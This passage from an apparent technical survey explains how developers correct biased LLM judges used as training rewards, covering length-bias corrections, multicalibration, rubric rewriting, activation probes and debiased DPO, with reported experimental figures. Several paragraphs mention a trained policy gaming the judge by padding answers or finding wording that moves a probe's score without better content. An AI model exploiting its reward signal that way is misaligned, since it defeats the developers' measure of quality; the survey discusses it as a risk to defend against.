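The fit held up less well when the problems changed. For a second set of runs, Agnihotri and Kapoor kept only the 1,758 training problems that the base model solved at most three times in eight attempts. They also added partial credit for the share of the solution before the first mistake, again according to the judge:

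$$\text{reward} = r + (1-r)\times 0.5 \times \text{progress}$$

where r is the corrected probability that the final answer is right. After 50 steps, MATH500 accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the answer key. With one seed, that difference could be chance, but accuracy on the training problems was lower too.

The judge had become overconfident. Its average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The formula had been fitted to labelled answers from problems of mixed difficulty, and about 36% of those answers were correct. It therefore overestimates the chance of success when a much smaller share of answers is correct.

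The damage came from the narrow gap between right and wrong answers, whose rewards averaged 0.73 and 0.41 instead of the answer key's 1 and 0. Some of this narrowing was deliberate, because partial credit raises the reward of wrong answers. If the judge had been overconfident by the same amount on every answer, the error would have cancelled out in GRPO. A new Platt fit on labelled hard problems could lower the average reward to the right level, but the researchers haven't tested whether it would also train a better policy.

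A Platt fit can worsen a judge's calibration on kinds of task other than the one used for the fit. Fitting the ordinary judge on mathematics increased its calibration error in all four other domains that the researchers tried, which included programming and instruction-following. On instruction-following, the error rose from 0.199 to 0.300. Fitting FuturixAI's judge on mathematics reduced its error in all four domains.

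### Adding terms for length and other features

To reorder answers, the formula needs information that the judge's score doesn't contain. Maia Polo and colleagues add measurable features of the output. For yes-or-no verdicts, their model is a Platt fit with extra terms:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_kx_k\right)$$

Each x is a feature, such as the number of words or the amount of bold text, and each c is the correction for one unit of that feature. If the judge outputs scores instead of probabilities, the same terms can go into the linear formula.

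Suppose the physician's labels show that the judge gives notes 0.02 points too much for every 100 words. The judge now scores two drafts of the same note:

| Draft | Words | Judge's score | Correction for length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 600 | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.70 |
| Concise | 300 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 0.72 |

The order reverses, so DPO would now train the policy to prefer the concise draft. In a GRPO group of just these two drafts, the padded draft's advantage would change from +1 to −1.

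A poor estimate can also do harm, because the order reverses whenever the correction is more than about 0.013 points per 100 words. If the true figure were 0.01, the judge's original preference would have been right, and the correction of 0.02 would have wrongly reversed it.

Using such a formula for training creates two further problems. First, the labels may come from different prompts, and complicated consultations tend to produce notes that are longer and worse. A fit that pools all the notes could then penalise length even if the longer of two notes on the same consultation is usually better. Comparing notes within each consultation avoids this. Second, a straight-line term has no limit. If the labelled notes range from 200 to 600 words and the fit adds a small bonus per word, a policy can earn an ever larger bonus by writing thousands of words, far outside the range the physician checked.

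#### Removing length without labels

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected reward models for length bias without human labels. They fitted a smooth curve to a large set of scores to estimate the average score at each answer length, then subtracted that average from each score. This assumes that longer answers are no better or worse on average than shorter ones, so any trend with length must be bias.

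They then used the corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO, taking the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They measured success by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and adjusts statistically for length. Compared with using uncorrected scores, the correction raised the win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and about 7 for Gemma-2-9B. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character produced much of this gain. In one of the Llama runs, the win rate was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with the fitted curve.

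These results show that a correction that reorders answers can change a policy considerably. They are weaker evidence that the policy improved, because the benchmark's own adjustment also gives no credit for length.

#### Judges that undervalue length

Maia Polo and colleagues compared six judges directly with human raters. All six valued length less than people did, the opposite of the usual bias, on both Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, a benchmark with detailed rubrics. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text.

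A judge can favor longer answers and still give length less weight than people do. Soumik's tests, described earlier, compared answers that deserved a tie, so any preference for the longer one counted as bias. Human raters on Chatbot Arena may favor longer answers even more than the judges do, either because those answers contain more or because the raters have the same bias. If so, a developer who assumes that judges overrate length and subtracts points for it would make the judge match these raters less closely.

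Part of the difference may also be a statistical effect. Suppose the judge's scores are noisy and people prefer longer answers. Length then helps to predict the human rating even if the judge has no bias against longer answers, so the fit gives length a positive weight. The formula still predicts human ratings better, but the weight doesn't measure how the judge responds to length.

### Telling a bias from a sign of quality

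Longer answers may score higher because the judge overrates length or because longer answers are better. The judge's own verdicts can't distinguish these explanations, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* In their model, answer A has quality θ_A and length x_A, and c is the strength of the judge's preference for length. Leaving aside any preference for the answer shown first, the log-odds that the judge picks A over B are

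$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + c\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Adding δ times its length to each answer's quality and subtracting δ from the length coefficient c leaves every comparison unchanged, whatever the value of δ. If the judge favours a long answer by 2 units, the answer may be 2 units better, or equally good with 2 units of length bias, or anything in between.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't help determine c. Xu and colleagues collected up to 6,320 comparisons per set of answers, and in all 48 sets the data gave exactly zero evidence for one value of c over another. A method for removing length bias that uses only the judge's verdicts therefore relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Huang and colleagues make the same assumption when they correct scores.

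Whether that assumption helps depends on the task. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries were better. After correcting for length, the judge identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 supplied the reference rankings, the corresponding share fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction helped when length and quality were unrelated and did harm once their correlation passed about 0.45, although this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across settings.

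LLMBar has sets of pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look more appealing. In one set, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while the human labels favoured it only 13%. A correction for length and formatting, fitted to the human labels, raised the judge's agreement with them from 58% to 86%. The labels supplied information missing from the judge's verdicts. On ordinary pairs, where the longer answer was better about as often as the judge preferred it, agreement hardly changed.

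#### A test with 40 labelled anchors

Xu and colleagues also propose a test for whether to apply a correction. It needs a small set of anchors, which are comparisons that have trusted labels from people or a strong judge. Developers check how often the original and corrected rankings agree with the anchors, and apply the correction only if the corrected rankings agree at least as often.

The researchers tried this on 60 sets of answers with known rankings. In some sets, length had nothing to do with quality, so correcting for it was right. In others, longer answers really were better. For each number of anchors, they drew 100 different samples from every set:

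| Anchors | Correction used when length was only a bias | Correction used when length tracked quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | almost never (2 errors in 6,000 decisions overall) |
| 10 | 34% | 0% |
| 20 | 49% | 0% |
| 40 | 59% | 0% |
| 60 | 51% | 0% |

The test is cautious. With 40 anchors, it made no harmful corrections but missed about four in ten useful ones. Since there were only 60 independent sets, the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. Where length was only a bias, the judges found 76% of the best answers with the test, compared with 85% if the developers had always applied the correction.

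Applying the correction by default is a poor choice for stronger judges. Of the 15 judges in the main experiment, five cheaper ones, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, improved by 20 to 32 percentage points after correction. Most of the stronger judges already found all the best answers and gained nothing, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 93% to 87%.

#### Writing the same answer at two lengths

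Developers can also measure the judge's response to length directly. They write a short and a long version of each answer, with the same content, and have the judge compare the two. The quality terms cancel, leaving only the effect of length. Xu and colleagues found that this supplied the missing information in every set they tried. In the clinic, developers could pad a note with empty phrases and see how much its score rises.

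This needs no expert labels, but it assumes that the added words are worthless. It also measures only the effect of the kind of padding used. GPT-4o-mini preferred answers with authoritative-sounding elaboration in every test pair but penalised obvious filler, so a correction based on the filler would have had the wrong sign for the elaboration.

Training can also change the relationship between length and quality. The base model's longer notes may be better because they cover more of the consultation, in which case expert labels would justify little or no correction for length. If the policy then learns to pad its notes, that correction becomes too small. Xu and colleagues tested their methods on fixed sets of answers and did not train a policy.

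### Correcting many groups at once

A single term for length applies the same correction to every kind of answer. With an even mix of coding and medical answers, it would correct nothing in the judge at the end of the previous section, because that judge's errors on long answers in the two groups cancel out. The formula needs a separate length term for each group.

Multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018, requires a judge's probabilities to be right on average within many overlapping groups at the same time. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that compare two answers. Let f be the judge's probability that a person prefers the first answer, and let Y be 1 if the person does and 0 otherwise. The bias for a group g is

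$$\max_{I}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y-f \;\big|\; \text{the pair is in } g,\ f \in I\,\big]\Big|$$

where I runs over bands of the judge's probability, such as 0.6 to 0.7. Looking at each band separately prevents errors at high and low probabilities from cancelling.

Suppose the judge gives the first answer a 60% chance in a large set of pairs, half with the longer answer first and half with the shorter one first:

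| Pairs | Judge's probability | How often people prefer the first answer | After group-wise correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer longer | 0.60 | 40% | 0.40 |
| First answer shorter | 0.60 | 80% | 0.80 |
| All pairs | 0.60 | 60% | |

The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, so a Platt fit would leave its scores unchanged. The group-wise correction changes the judge's choice in the first row, which would swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs for DPO.

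Developers don't have to list the groups in advance. The method, called CaLLM, turns each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracts one embedding from the other. An algorithm then uses decision trees to search the resulting numbers and the judge's score for groups of pairs where the predictions are still wrong, and corrects those predictions. The embeddings can come from the judge's internal states or from a separate small model, so the method also works with judges available only through an API. Developers can also add known groups, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer.

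The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets, mostly of human preferences, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. To measure length bias, they sorted the pairs in each length group by the judge's probability and added up the differences between prediction and verdict. The table gives the largest build-up in any group, as a percentage:

| Dataset | Labelled comparisons | Original judge | CaLLM | CaLLM with known groups |
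|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

On the PKU dataset, a Platt fit reduced the error only from 22.5 to 18.6. CaLLM also predicted 69% of the human choices correctly, compared with 63% for the original judge and 64% after a Platt fit. CaLLM therefore reversed many of the judge's wrong choices.

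The method needs far more labels than a Platt fit. In each test, the researchers fitted it on four-fifths of the dataset, about 59,000 comparisons for PKU and 570 for MT-Bench. With 570 comparisons, it barely reduced the length bias, although part of the remaining error is probably due to chance. A developer with 40 labels would do better with a simple formula. A later section discusses when to switch to a more flexible one.

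*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also gives a guarantee, but it is weakest where training is most dangerous. If developers name a group that makes up a share p of the pairs, and all its pairs fall in one probability band, the remaining bias is at most

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{v}{p}}$$

where α is the error that the fit tolerates and v, which is never more than 1/4, is the average of f(1 − f) in the group. For the same v, a group as rare as the notes with invented vital signs (1.6%) has a limit 5.6 times as high as one that covers half the pairs. If nobody names the group, the limit also depends on how well the embeddings capture either the group or the judge's errors in it.

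Nobody has published a training run against a judge corrected in this way. Group-wise correction should stay more accurate than a Platt fit when training changes how common each group is, because each group has its own correction. But if the policy starts writing outputs unlike any that the experts labelled, the decision trees will have been fitted without similar data, and their corrections could be wrong in ways the policy can exploit.

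## Changing the judge's instructions or reading its internal states

If the judge overrates notes that contain an invented diagnosis, a fitted curve or a length term won't identify those notes. Developers can also use the expert labels to change what the judge's score depends on, either by rewriting the judge's instructions or by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations.

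### Rewriting the rubric from disagreements

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Run the judge on labelled outputs and collect the cases where it disagrees with the expert.
2. Have a person or a language model read those cases and propose a changed rubric.
3. Score other labelled outputs, which the rewriter has not seen, with both the old rubric and the new one.
4. Keep the new rubric if it agrees better with the expert, then repeat.

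Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* recommends 30 to 50 expert-labelled samples, each with a written reason for the verdict. The reasons help a lot in the second step because a comment such as "nobody took a blood pressure" shows which rule is missing, whereas a score of 0.5 shows only that the physician disliked something about the note.

An early automatic version is AutoCalibrate, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, built on GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 small samples of texts with human expert scores and asked it to work out the criteria behind the scores. For news summaries, different samples and repeated attempts produced 60 drafts for each quality, such as fluency. The researchers kept the drafts that correlated best with the experts, showed GPT-4 a few cases where each draft had gone badly wrong, and asked for revisions. In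 one rubric for fluency, the line about style changed like this:

| Score level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High | Captures the article's tone and style | Also uses the right genre and format, so no list of bullet points |
| Medium | Captures the article's tone and style | Attempts this, with some inconsistencies in style or format |
| Low | Fails to capture the tone and style | Also uses the wrong genre or format |

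A well-written list of bullet points could earn full marks for style under the old rubric line, but it loses points under the new one, so a plainer summary of the same article can now score higher. A formula could make the same correction only if the developers had already thought of counting bullet points. The rubric's rank correlation with the experts rose only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.64.

Averaged over four qualities on the same dataset, the correlation was 0.578 when GPT-4 had no criteria, 0.614 with drafted criteria and 0.638 with revised criteria. More than half of the gain came from having written criteria, so a judge that already has a detailed rubric has less to gain.

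### Automatic prompt optimisers

Developers can now run this loop with general-purpose prompt optimisers. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, compared five of them on judges:

- GEPA has a language model read the judge's failures and rewrite the prompt. It keeps several prompts alive at once if they do well on different examples.
- SIMBA adds either a new rule or a worked example at each step.
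- Rubric Synthesis changes only the rubric. A stronger model writes twelve candidates, six from scratch and six by revising the current rubric, and the best scorer on a small batch wins.
- Two search methods, simulated annealing and a tree-structured Parzen estimator, leave the instructions alone and look for the best set of labelled examples to include in the prompt.

The judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, scored 500 turns of German and English conversations with shopping chatbots on a scale from 1 to 5, and human annotators supplied the labels. Each optimiser ran six times as labels accumulated. For GPT-5.4-nano, SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis had the lowest average error, about 0.48 points. For Gemma 4, SIMBA alone was best, at 0.50. Using more tokens often did not reduce the error. On Gemma 4, for example, the largest version of SIMBA used 40% more tokens than the medium one with no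 improvement.

Kleinkop and colleagues then tested what happens when the outputs change, which they also do during training. In these runs, the distribution of human scores shifted abruptly after item 214. The table shows the error of GPT-5.4-nano relative to its original prompt in the type of run where Rubric Synthesis did worst (medians of three runs):

| Method | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next update | After the last update |
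|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis | 55% lower | 78% higher | 106% higher | 36% lower |
| GEPA | 46% lower | 9% higher | 10% higher | 27% lower |
| GEPA, then example search | 57% lower | 14% lower | 24% lower | 19% lower |
| Example search | 12% lower | 12% lower | 12% lower | 7% lower |

A rubric that had halved the judge's error nearly doubled it once the outputs changed. The next update made things worse, probably because the optimiser had new labels for writing rubrics but chose among the finished rubrics using items 96 to 163, which all came from before the shift. In the other two types of run, rewritten rubrics did much less damage or none. Still, the labels used to choose between rubrics should come from outputs like those the policy will write, which is another reason to label the judge-optimised model's outputs.

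Rubrics with several criteria are harder to improve. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) had a large Qwen3 model use expert scores to rewrite the instructions of a smaller one, which scored news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In six of ten set-ups, no rewritten prompt beat the initial "Rate from 1 to 5". One set-up accepted every rewrite without checking it on held-out labels, and the judge's average correlation with the experts fell from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven steps.

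Tuning a separate prompt for each criterion, with a check on held-out labels, worked best, raising the correlation from 0.274 to 0.305. But when Darshan and Divekar pasted the best instruction for each criterion into one prompt, the correlation dropped to 0.220, lower than with the generic prompt. Scoring each criterion in a separate call is therefore the better choice for developers who can afford it.

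Expert labels seem essential to the method, since disagreements between judges can't reveal a mistake that they all make. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to do without expert labels by rewriting the criteria on which five judges disagreed most with one another. The judges' agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change (a difference of −0.007 in rank correlation, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

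### Rubrics that look good by chance

Suppose an optimiser writes 20 rubrics, and each would agree with the physician on 70% of all notes. The developers compare them on 40 labelled notes. Any one rubric has an 11% chance of agreeing on at least 32 of the 40, or 80%. If the rubrics' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-0.11)^{20}\approx 0.90$$

The developers would pick that rubric and report an improvement of ten points or more that doesn't exist. The more candidates they try, the better the winner looks:

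| Candidates compared on 40 notes | Average apparent agreement of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 60 | 86% |

Rubrics for the same judge usually share some errors, which reduces the effect. Even if shared errors account for half of the variance in their scores, the best of 20 rubrics would still appear nearly ten points better than it is. AutoCalibrate compares 60 drafts and then many revisions, and makes its final choice on the same expert labels it used for drafting. The smallest version of Rubric Synthesis compares 13 rubrics on five items.

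Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the expected overstatement when the labels are fresh:

$$(1-q)\,d\,\kappa_K$$

Here d is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, q is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences in quality, and κ_K is the expected value of the largest of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16). With 16 candidates, a standard deviation of 7 points and q = 0.5, the winner's score is about 6 points too high. If the candidates are all equally good, q is 0 and the winner's score is about 12 points too high.

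Their experiments used classification and maths rather than judging, but the same statistics apply. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's reported gain at sorting bank customers' questions was 18.8 points, but the real gain on 600 other questions was 1.2 points. On maths problems, the reported gain was 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse. With 256 validation examples, the reported and real gains were within 3 points of each other.

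The remedy is a separate test set. The held-out labels in the third step of the loop can't serve as one for long, because after several rounds they have helped to choose the rubric. Developers need one group of labels to show the rewriter, another to choose between rubrics, and a third to use only once, at the end. Chrome for Developers suggests 15 to 20 new samples for this "final exam". This removes the bias, but with so few samples the result is noisy. A rubric with a true agreement of 70% will score 80% or more on 20 notes about a quarter of the time. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused examples cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

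*HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA and 200 examples to tune Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for spotting invented citations. It measured the result on a separate set and warns that prompt optimisers "leak by default". Claude Opus 4.7 with the original prompt still caught far more of the invented citations than the tuned Haiku, so it may be worth trying a stronger judge before rewriting a weak one's rubric.

A test set measures how good the chosen rubric is, but it doesn't help you choose a better one. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, including one that required the winner on half of the examples to win again on the other half, but the final prompts were no better. With a few dozen labels, it's safer to compare only a handful of rubrics, or to write just one, as in the clinical experiment.

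It also helps to compare the old and new rubrics only on the notes where they disagree. Suppose the new rubric corrects six of the judge's 40 verdicts and spoils two. Agreement rises by ten points, but eight coin flips would give six or more heads 14% of the time, so the gain could be due to chance. The physician can then read the changed line and say whether it states a real rule of good notes, which requires no further labels.

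### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The judge's verdict comes from the last layer only. A probe uses activations from the whole series to predict the expert's choice, and the judge itself stays as it is. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained theirs in three steps:

1. Run the judge twice on each labelled pair of answers, once in each order, and save the activations at the point where it is about to give its verdict. Averaging the two runs cancels any preference for the answer shown first.
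2. Apply the judge's own final output step to every layer. This gives one number per layer, which shows how far that layer already leans towards answer A.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from these numbers:

$$P(\text{human prefers A})=\sigma(b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_Lv_L)$$

Here v₁ to v_L are the leanings of the L layers, and b and the weights w are fitted to the labels. For a judge with 40 layers, there are 41 parameters to fit. A richer version skips the output step and uses the raw activations, compressed to 48 numbers.

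A simplified example shows how a probe can recover a preference that is missing from the verdict. Suppose the judge's activations contain one number for the difference in quality between two answers and another for the difference in length, and the verdict is the quality difference plus twice the length difference. If answer A is better by 1 but shorter by 1, the verdict is 1 − 2 = −1 and the judge picks B. A Platt fit uses only the −1, while the probe uses both numbers and learns from the labels how to weight them, so nobody has to identify length as the problem in advance. If it learns a weight of 1 for quality and 0.2 for length, it computes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and picks A.

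Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on adversarial pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer looks more appealing. The judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The simple probe matched 75.8% of them and the richer one 84.6%. Much of the probes' accuracy comes from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would be right about 80% of the time. But after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the richer probe still reached 68.6%, versus 50.7% with shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain some information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect.

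### Where a probe helps

To compare probes with cheaper repairs, Mukherjee and Sitaram took six judges and four benchmarks, which makes 24 judge–benchmark pairs, and gave every method the same 256 human labels:

| Method | Average agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 56.8% |
| Majority of five verdicts | 58.1% |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 60.0% |
| Instruction to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
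| Simple probe | 68.2% |

All of the probe's advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it beat the other methods by 17 to 21 points. It was 1 to 5 points worse on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena. The instruction in the table was a fixed warning, not a rubric rewritten from disagreements, so the study doesn't show whether a probe or a rewritten rubric makes better use of 256 labels.

The full set of 50 judges and eight benchmarks shows the same pattern. The simple probe scored 30 points higher than averaging the verdict over both orders on LLMBar, 16 points higher on RewardBench 2, and about 5 points higher on two other benchmarks. On the remaining four, the difference was between −2 and +1 points. Those four include Chatbot Arena and two datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and safety, which are closer to ordinary use than LLMBar is.

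Probes also gave no clear gain on two datasets of answers in Indian languages, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. This matters for GRPO because the judge usually scores each answer separately. The evidence is mixed, though, because an earlier method that combined scores from several layers improved single-answer scoring on other datasets.

To decide whether a probe is worth building, developers can measure how often length alone predicts the expert's choice. Across the eight benchmarks, this figure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain over the raw verdict. The researchers suggest as a rule of thumb that below about 75%, averaging over both orders does nearly as well as the probe.

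#### Probes and fine-tuning

The study's most striking comparison is with full fine-tuning, which changes all of the judge's weights. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,349 human labels, trained a probe for the original model on the same labels, and tested both on 590 other pairs:

| Test pairs | Original judge | After full fine-tuning | Original judge with probe |
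|---|---|---|---|
| All 590 | 70.0% | 65.9% | 75.3% |
| Safety (225) | 71.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| Other (365) | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% |

The probe's lead over the original judge is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 1.7 to 8.3 points). Its lead over fine-tuning depends on how the judge is fine-tuned. The researchers used default settings, and the fine-tuning mainly taught the judge to answer in the right format. They don't claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning.

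In another of their tests, however, LoRA did better than the probe. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with 256 labels on four judges and three benchmarks. LoRA raised average agreement from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the probe raised it to 63.4%. On safety pairs, LoRA raised agreement from 66.7% to 75.3%, while the probe lowered it to 59.2%. A developer who can train the judge's weights should try LoRA before a probe.

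### Models trained on a probe's labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram also checked whether better labels lead to better training. They labelled the same pairs of answers with the judge's verdicts, with the probe and with the human labels, and trained a small policy on each version with DPO. The table shows how accurately the trained policies picked the human-preferred answer in held-out pairs:

| Benchmark and judge | Policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
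|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5-7B | 3B | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2-9B | 1.5B | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-7B | 3B | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

On LLMBar, the probe's labels recovered about 90% of the difference between verdict labels and human labels for the smaller policy. On RewardBench 2, the gains were 1 to 3 points, and a repeat of the last row's experiment showed no gain. Training on only 256 or 512 pairs in that row's set-up gave a gain of 2.9 points.

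These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The LLMBar test has only 80 pairs, and a policy could score about 80% on it by learning to prefer shorter answers. The experiment measured which of two existing answers a policy favoured, so it provides little evidence about whether the policy would write better ones. It also used the two benchmarks where probes help most.

### Auditing, access and training pressure

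An auditor can read a rubric and compare it with earlier versions. A physician who knows nothing about machine learning can object to a rule that gives credit for vital signs nobody measured. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) adds that revising prompts by hand leaves a poor record of what changed and why, which is one argument for an optimiser that logs each version. But the judge may not apply a written rule, so the auditor still has to give it notes that break the rule and check whether their scores fall.

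A probe with 41 weights is small, but none of the weights corresponds to a rule that a physician could check. Auditors can only test the probe from outside, for example by padding an answer and checking whether the prediction changes, or by removing the influence of length as Mukherjee and Sitaram did. These tests can miss faults that nobody thought to look for.

Rewriting a rubric works with any judge, including models available only through an API. A probe needs the judge's activations, so in practice the judge must have downloadable weights, and each probe is specific to one judge. When Mukherjee and Sitaram applied a probe trained on 49 judges to a fiftieth, without labels for that judge, agreement improved by 8 points on LLMBar but fell slightly on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

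Policies have been trained against rewritten rubrics in the clinical experiment and in Ye and Benton's longer comparison of rewritten prompts with fine-tuned judges. The study's only evidence for probes, by contrast, comes from DPO, where the policy cannot adapt to the probe. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when the researchers applied it unchanged to RewardBench 2, so a probe could also fail under GRPO as the policy's outputs move away from the labelled ones. The policy might even find wording that shifts the judge's activations in the rewarded direction without improving the answer, and developers could not detect this from the probe's weights.

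## Leaving the judge as it is and correcting the training objective

A rewritten rubric or a probe changes how outputs are scored. Developers can instead keep the judge's labels, errors included, use the expert labels to estimate how much those errors distort the training loss, and subtract the estimated distortion. They don't have to work out which kinds of output the judge gets wrong, but they need a lot of expert labels. Of the tests described below, those with a reported label count used more than a thousand.

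### Correcting an average

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 clinical notes. A physician reviews 100 of them, chosen at random, and passes 72, while the judge passed 82 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on these notes is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 80 − 10 = 70%. As a formula, with ẑ for the judge's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and z for the physician's, the estimate is

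$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j-\hat z_j)$$

where N is the number of notes the judge scored and n the number the physician labelled. The physician's verdicts alone would give 72%. But the judge passed slightly more of the 100 notes than of the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little better than average, and the formula allows for that.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of labels. If developers repeated the procedure with many random samples, the estimates would average to the physician's true pass rate, however biased the judge is. A refinement, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms, which reduces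 the influence of a poor judge.

Subtracting those 10 points from every note's score would leave training unchanged, so developers have to apply the same idea to the loss instead.

### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for DPO. Let ℓ(p, z) be the DPO loss for a pair of responses p when the label z gives the winner. Their method, Debiased DPO, minimises

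$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(p_i,\hat z_i)}_{\text{loss on the judge's labels}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,\big[\ell(p_j,z_j)-\ell(p_j,\hat z_j)\big]}_{\text{correction from human labels}}$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the judge's choices. The second term uses the n pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. For each pair, the bracket subtracts the loss for the judge's choice and adds the loss for the human one, so it is zero when the two agree.

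Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a concise note and a padded one, and the judge chooses the padded note in 80% of them. Physicians label a random 100 of the pairs and choose the padded note in 30, while the judge chose it in 80 of the same 100. If the developers replace the judge's labels with the physicians' for those 100 pairs, 750 of the 1,000 labels still favour padding. Debiased DPO subtracts the 50-point gap between the judge and the physicians from the judge's overall rate of 80%, and so estimates that physicians would choose the padded note in 30% of all pairs. If the policy treats all these pairs alike, it learns to pad its notes when trained on the mixed labels and to write concisely when trained with the corrected loss.

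The weight w corrects for a difference between the sources of the two sets. The judge might label drafts from the current base model, for example, while the human labels come from an older model's drafts. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂,

$$w=\frac{q_J(y_1)}{q_H(y_1)}\times\frac{q_J(y_2)}{q_H(y_2)}$$

where q_J is the probability that the source of the judge-labelled responses writes a given response, and q_H is the same for the human-labelled ones. If the current model writes the first draft four times as often as the older model did and the second half as often, the pair counts double. When both sets come from the same model, every weight is 1. The ratio compares only responses, so the two sets still need the same mix of prompts.

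### Estimating the policy's win rate

DPO assumes that each response has a score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. No scores fit if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xia and colleagues' second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), avoids this assumption. It estimates the policy's win rate, which is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to the base model's, and trains the policy to maximise that rate minus a KL penalty. Each training step has three parts:

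1. The current policy and the base model respond to a batch of prompts, and the judge compares the responses. This gives the judge's estimate of the win rate.
2. On the human-labelled pairs, the method averages the difference between the judge's verdict and the human one. It weights each pair by how often the current policy and the base model would have written it, compared with the model that did.
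3. The method subtracts this average from the judge's estimate and updates the policy.

Xia and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated win rate can reach the semiparametric efficiency bound. This is the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have in large samples, given the same human labels and without assuming a particular form for human preferences.

The proof assumes that there are far more judge labels than human labels, and that the judge's preference probabilities approach the human ones as the data grow. A judge with a lasting bias fails the second condition. DIPO can still remove that bias if its weights are accurate, but the proof no longer guarantees the lowest possible variance. The variance bound also applies only to the estimated win rate of a given policy, so it doesn't imply that DIPO trains the best policy.

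An error in DIPO's weights does little harm if the judge is nearly right, because the two errors appear in the regret bound only as a product. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a method with a related safeguard in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method converges on the right answer if either its model of preferences or its model of the reference policy is correct.

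### Tests on text

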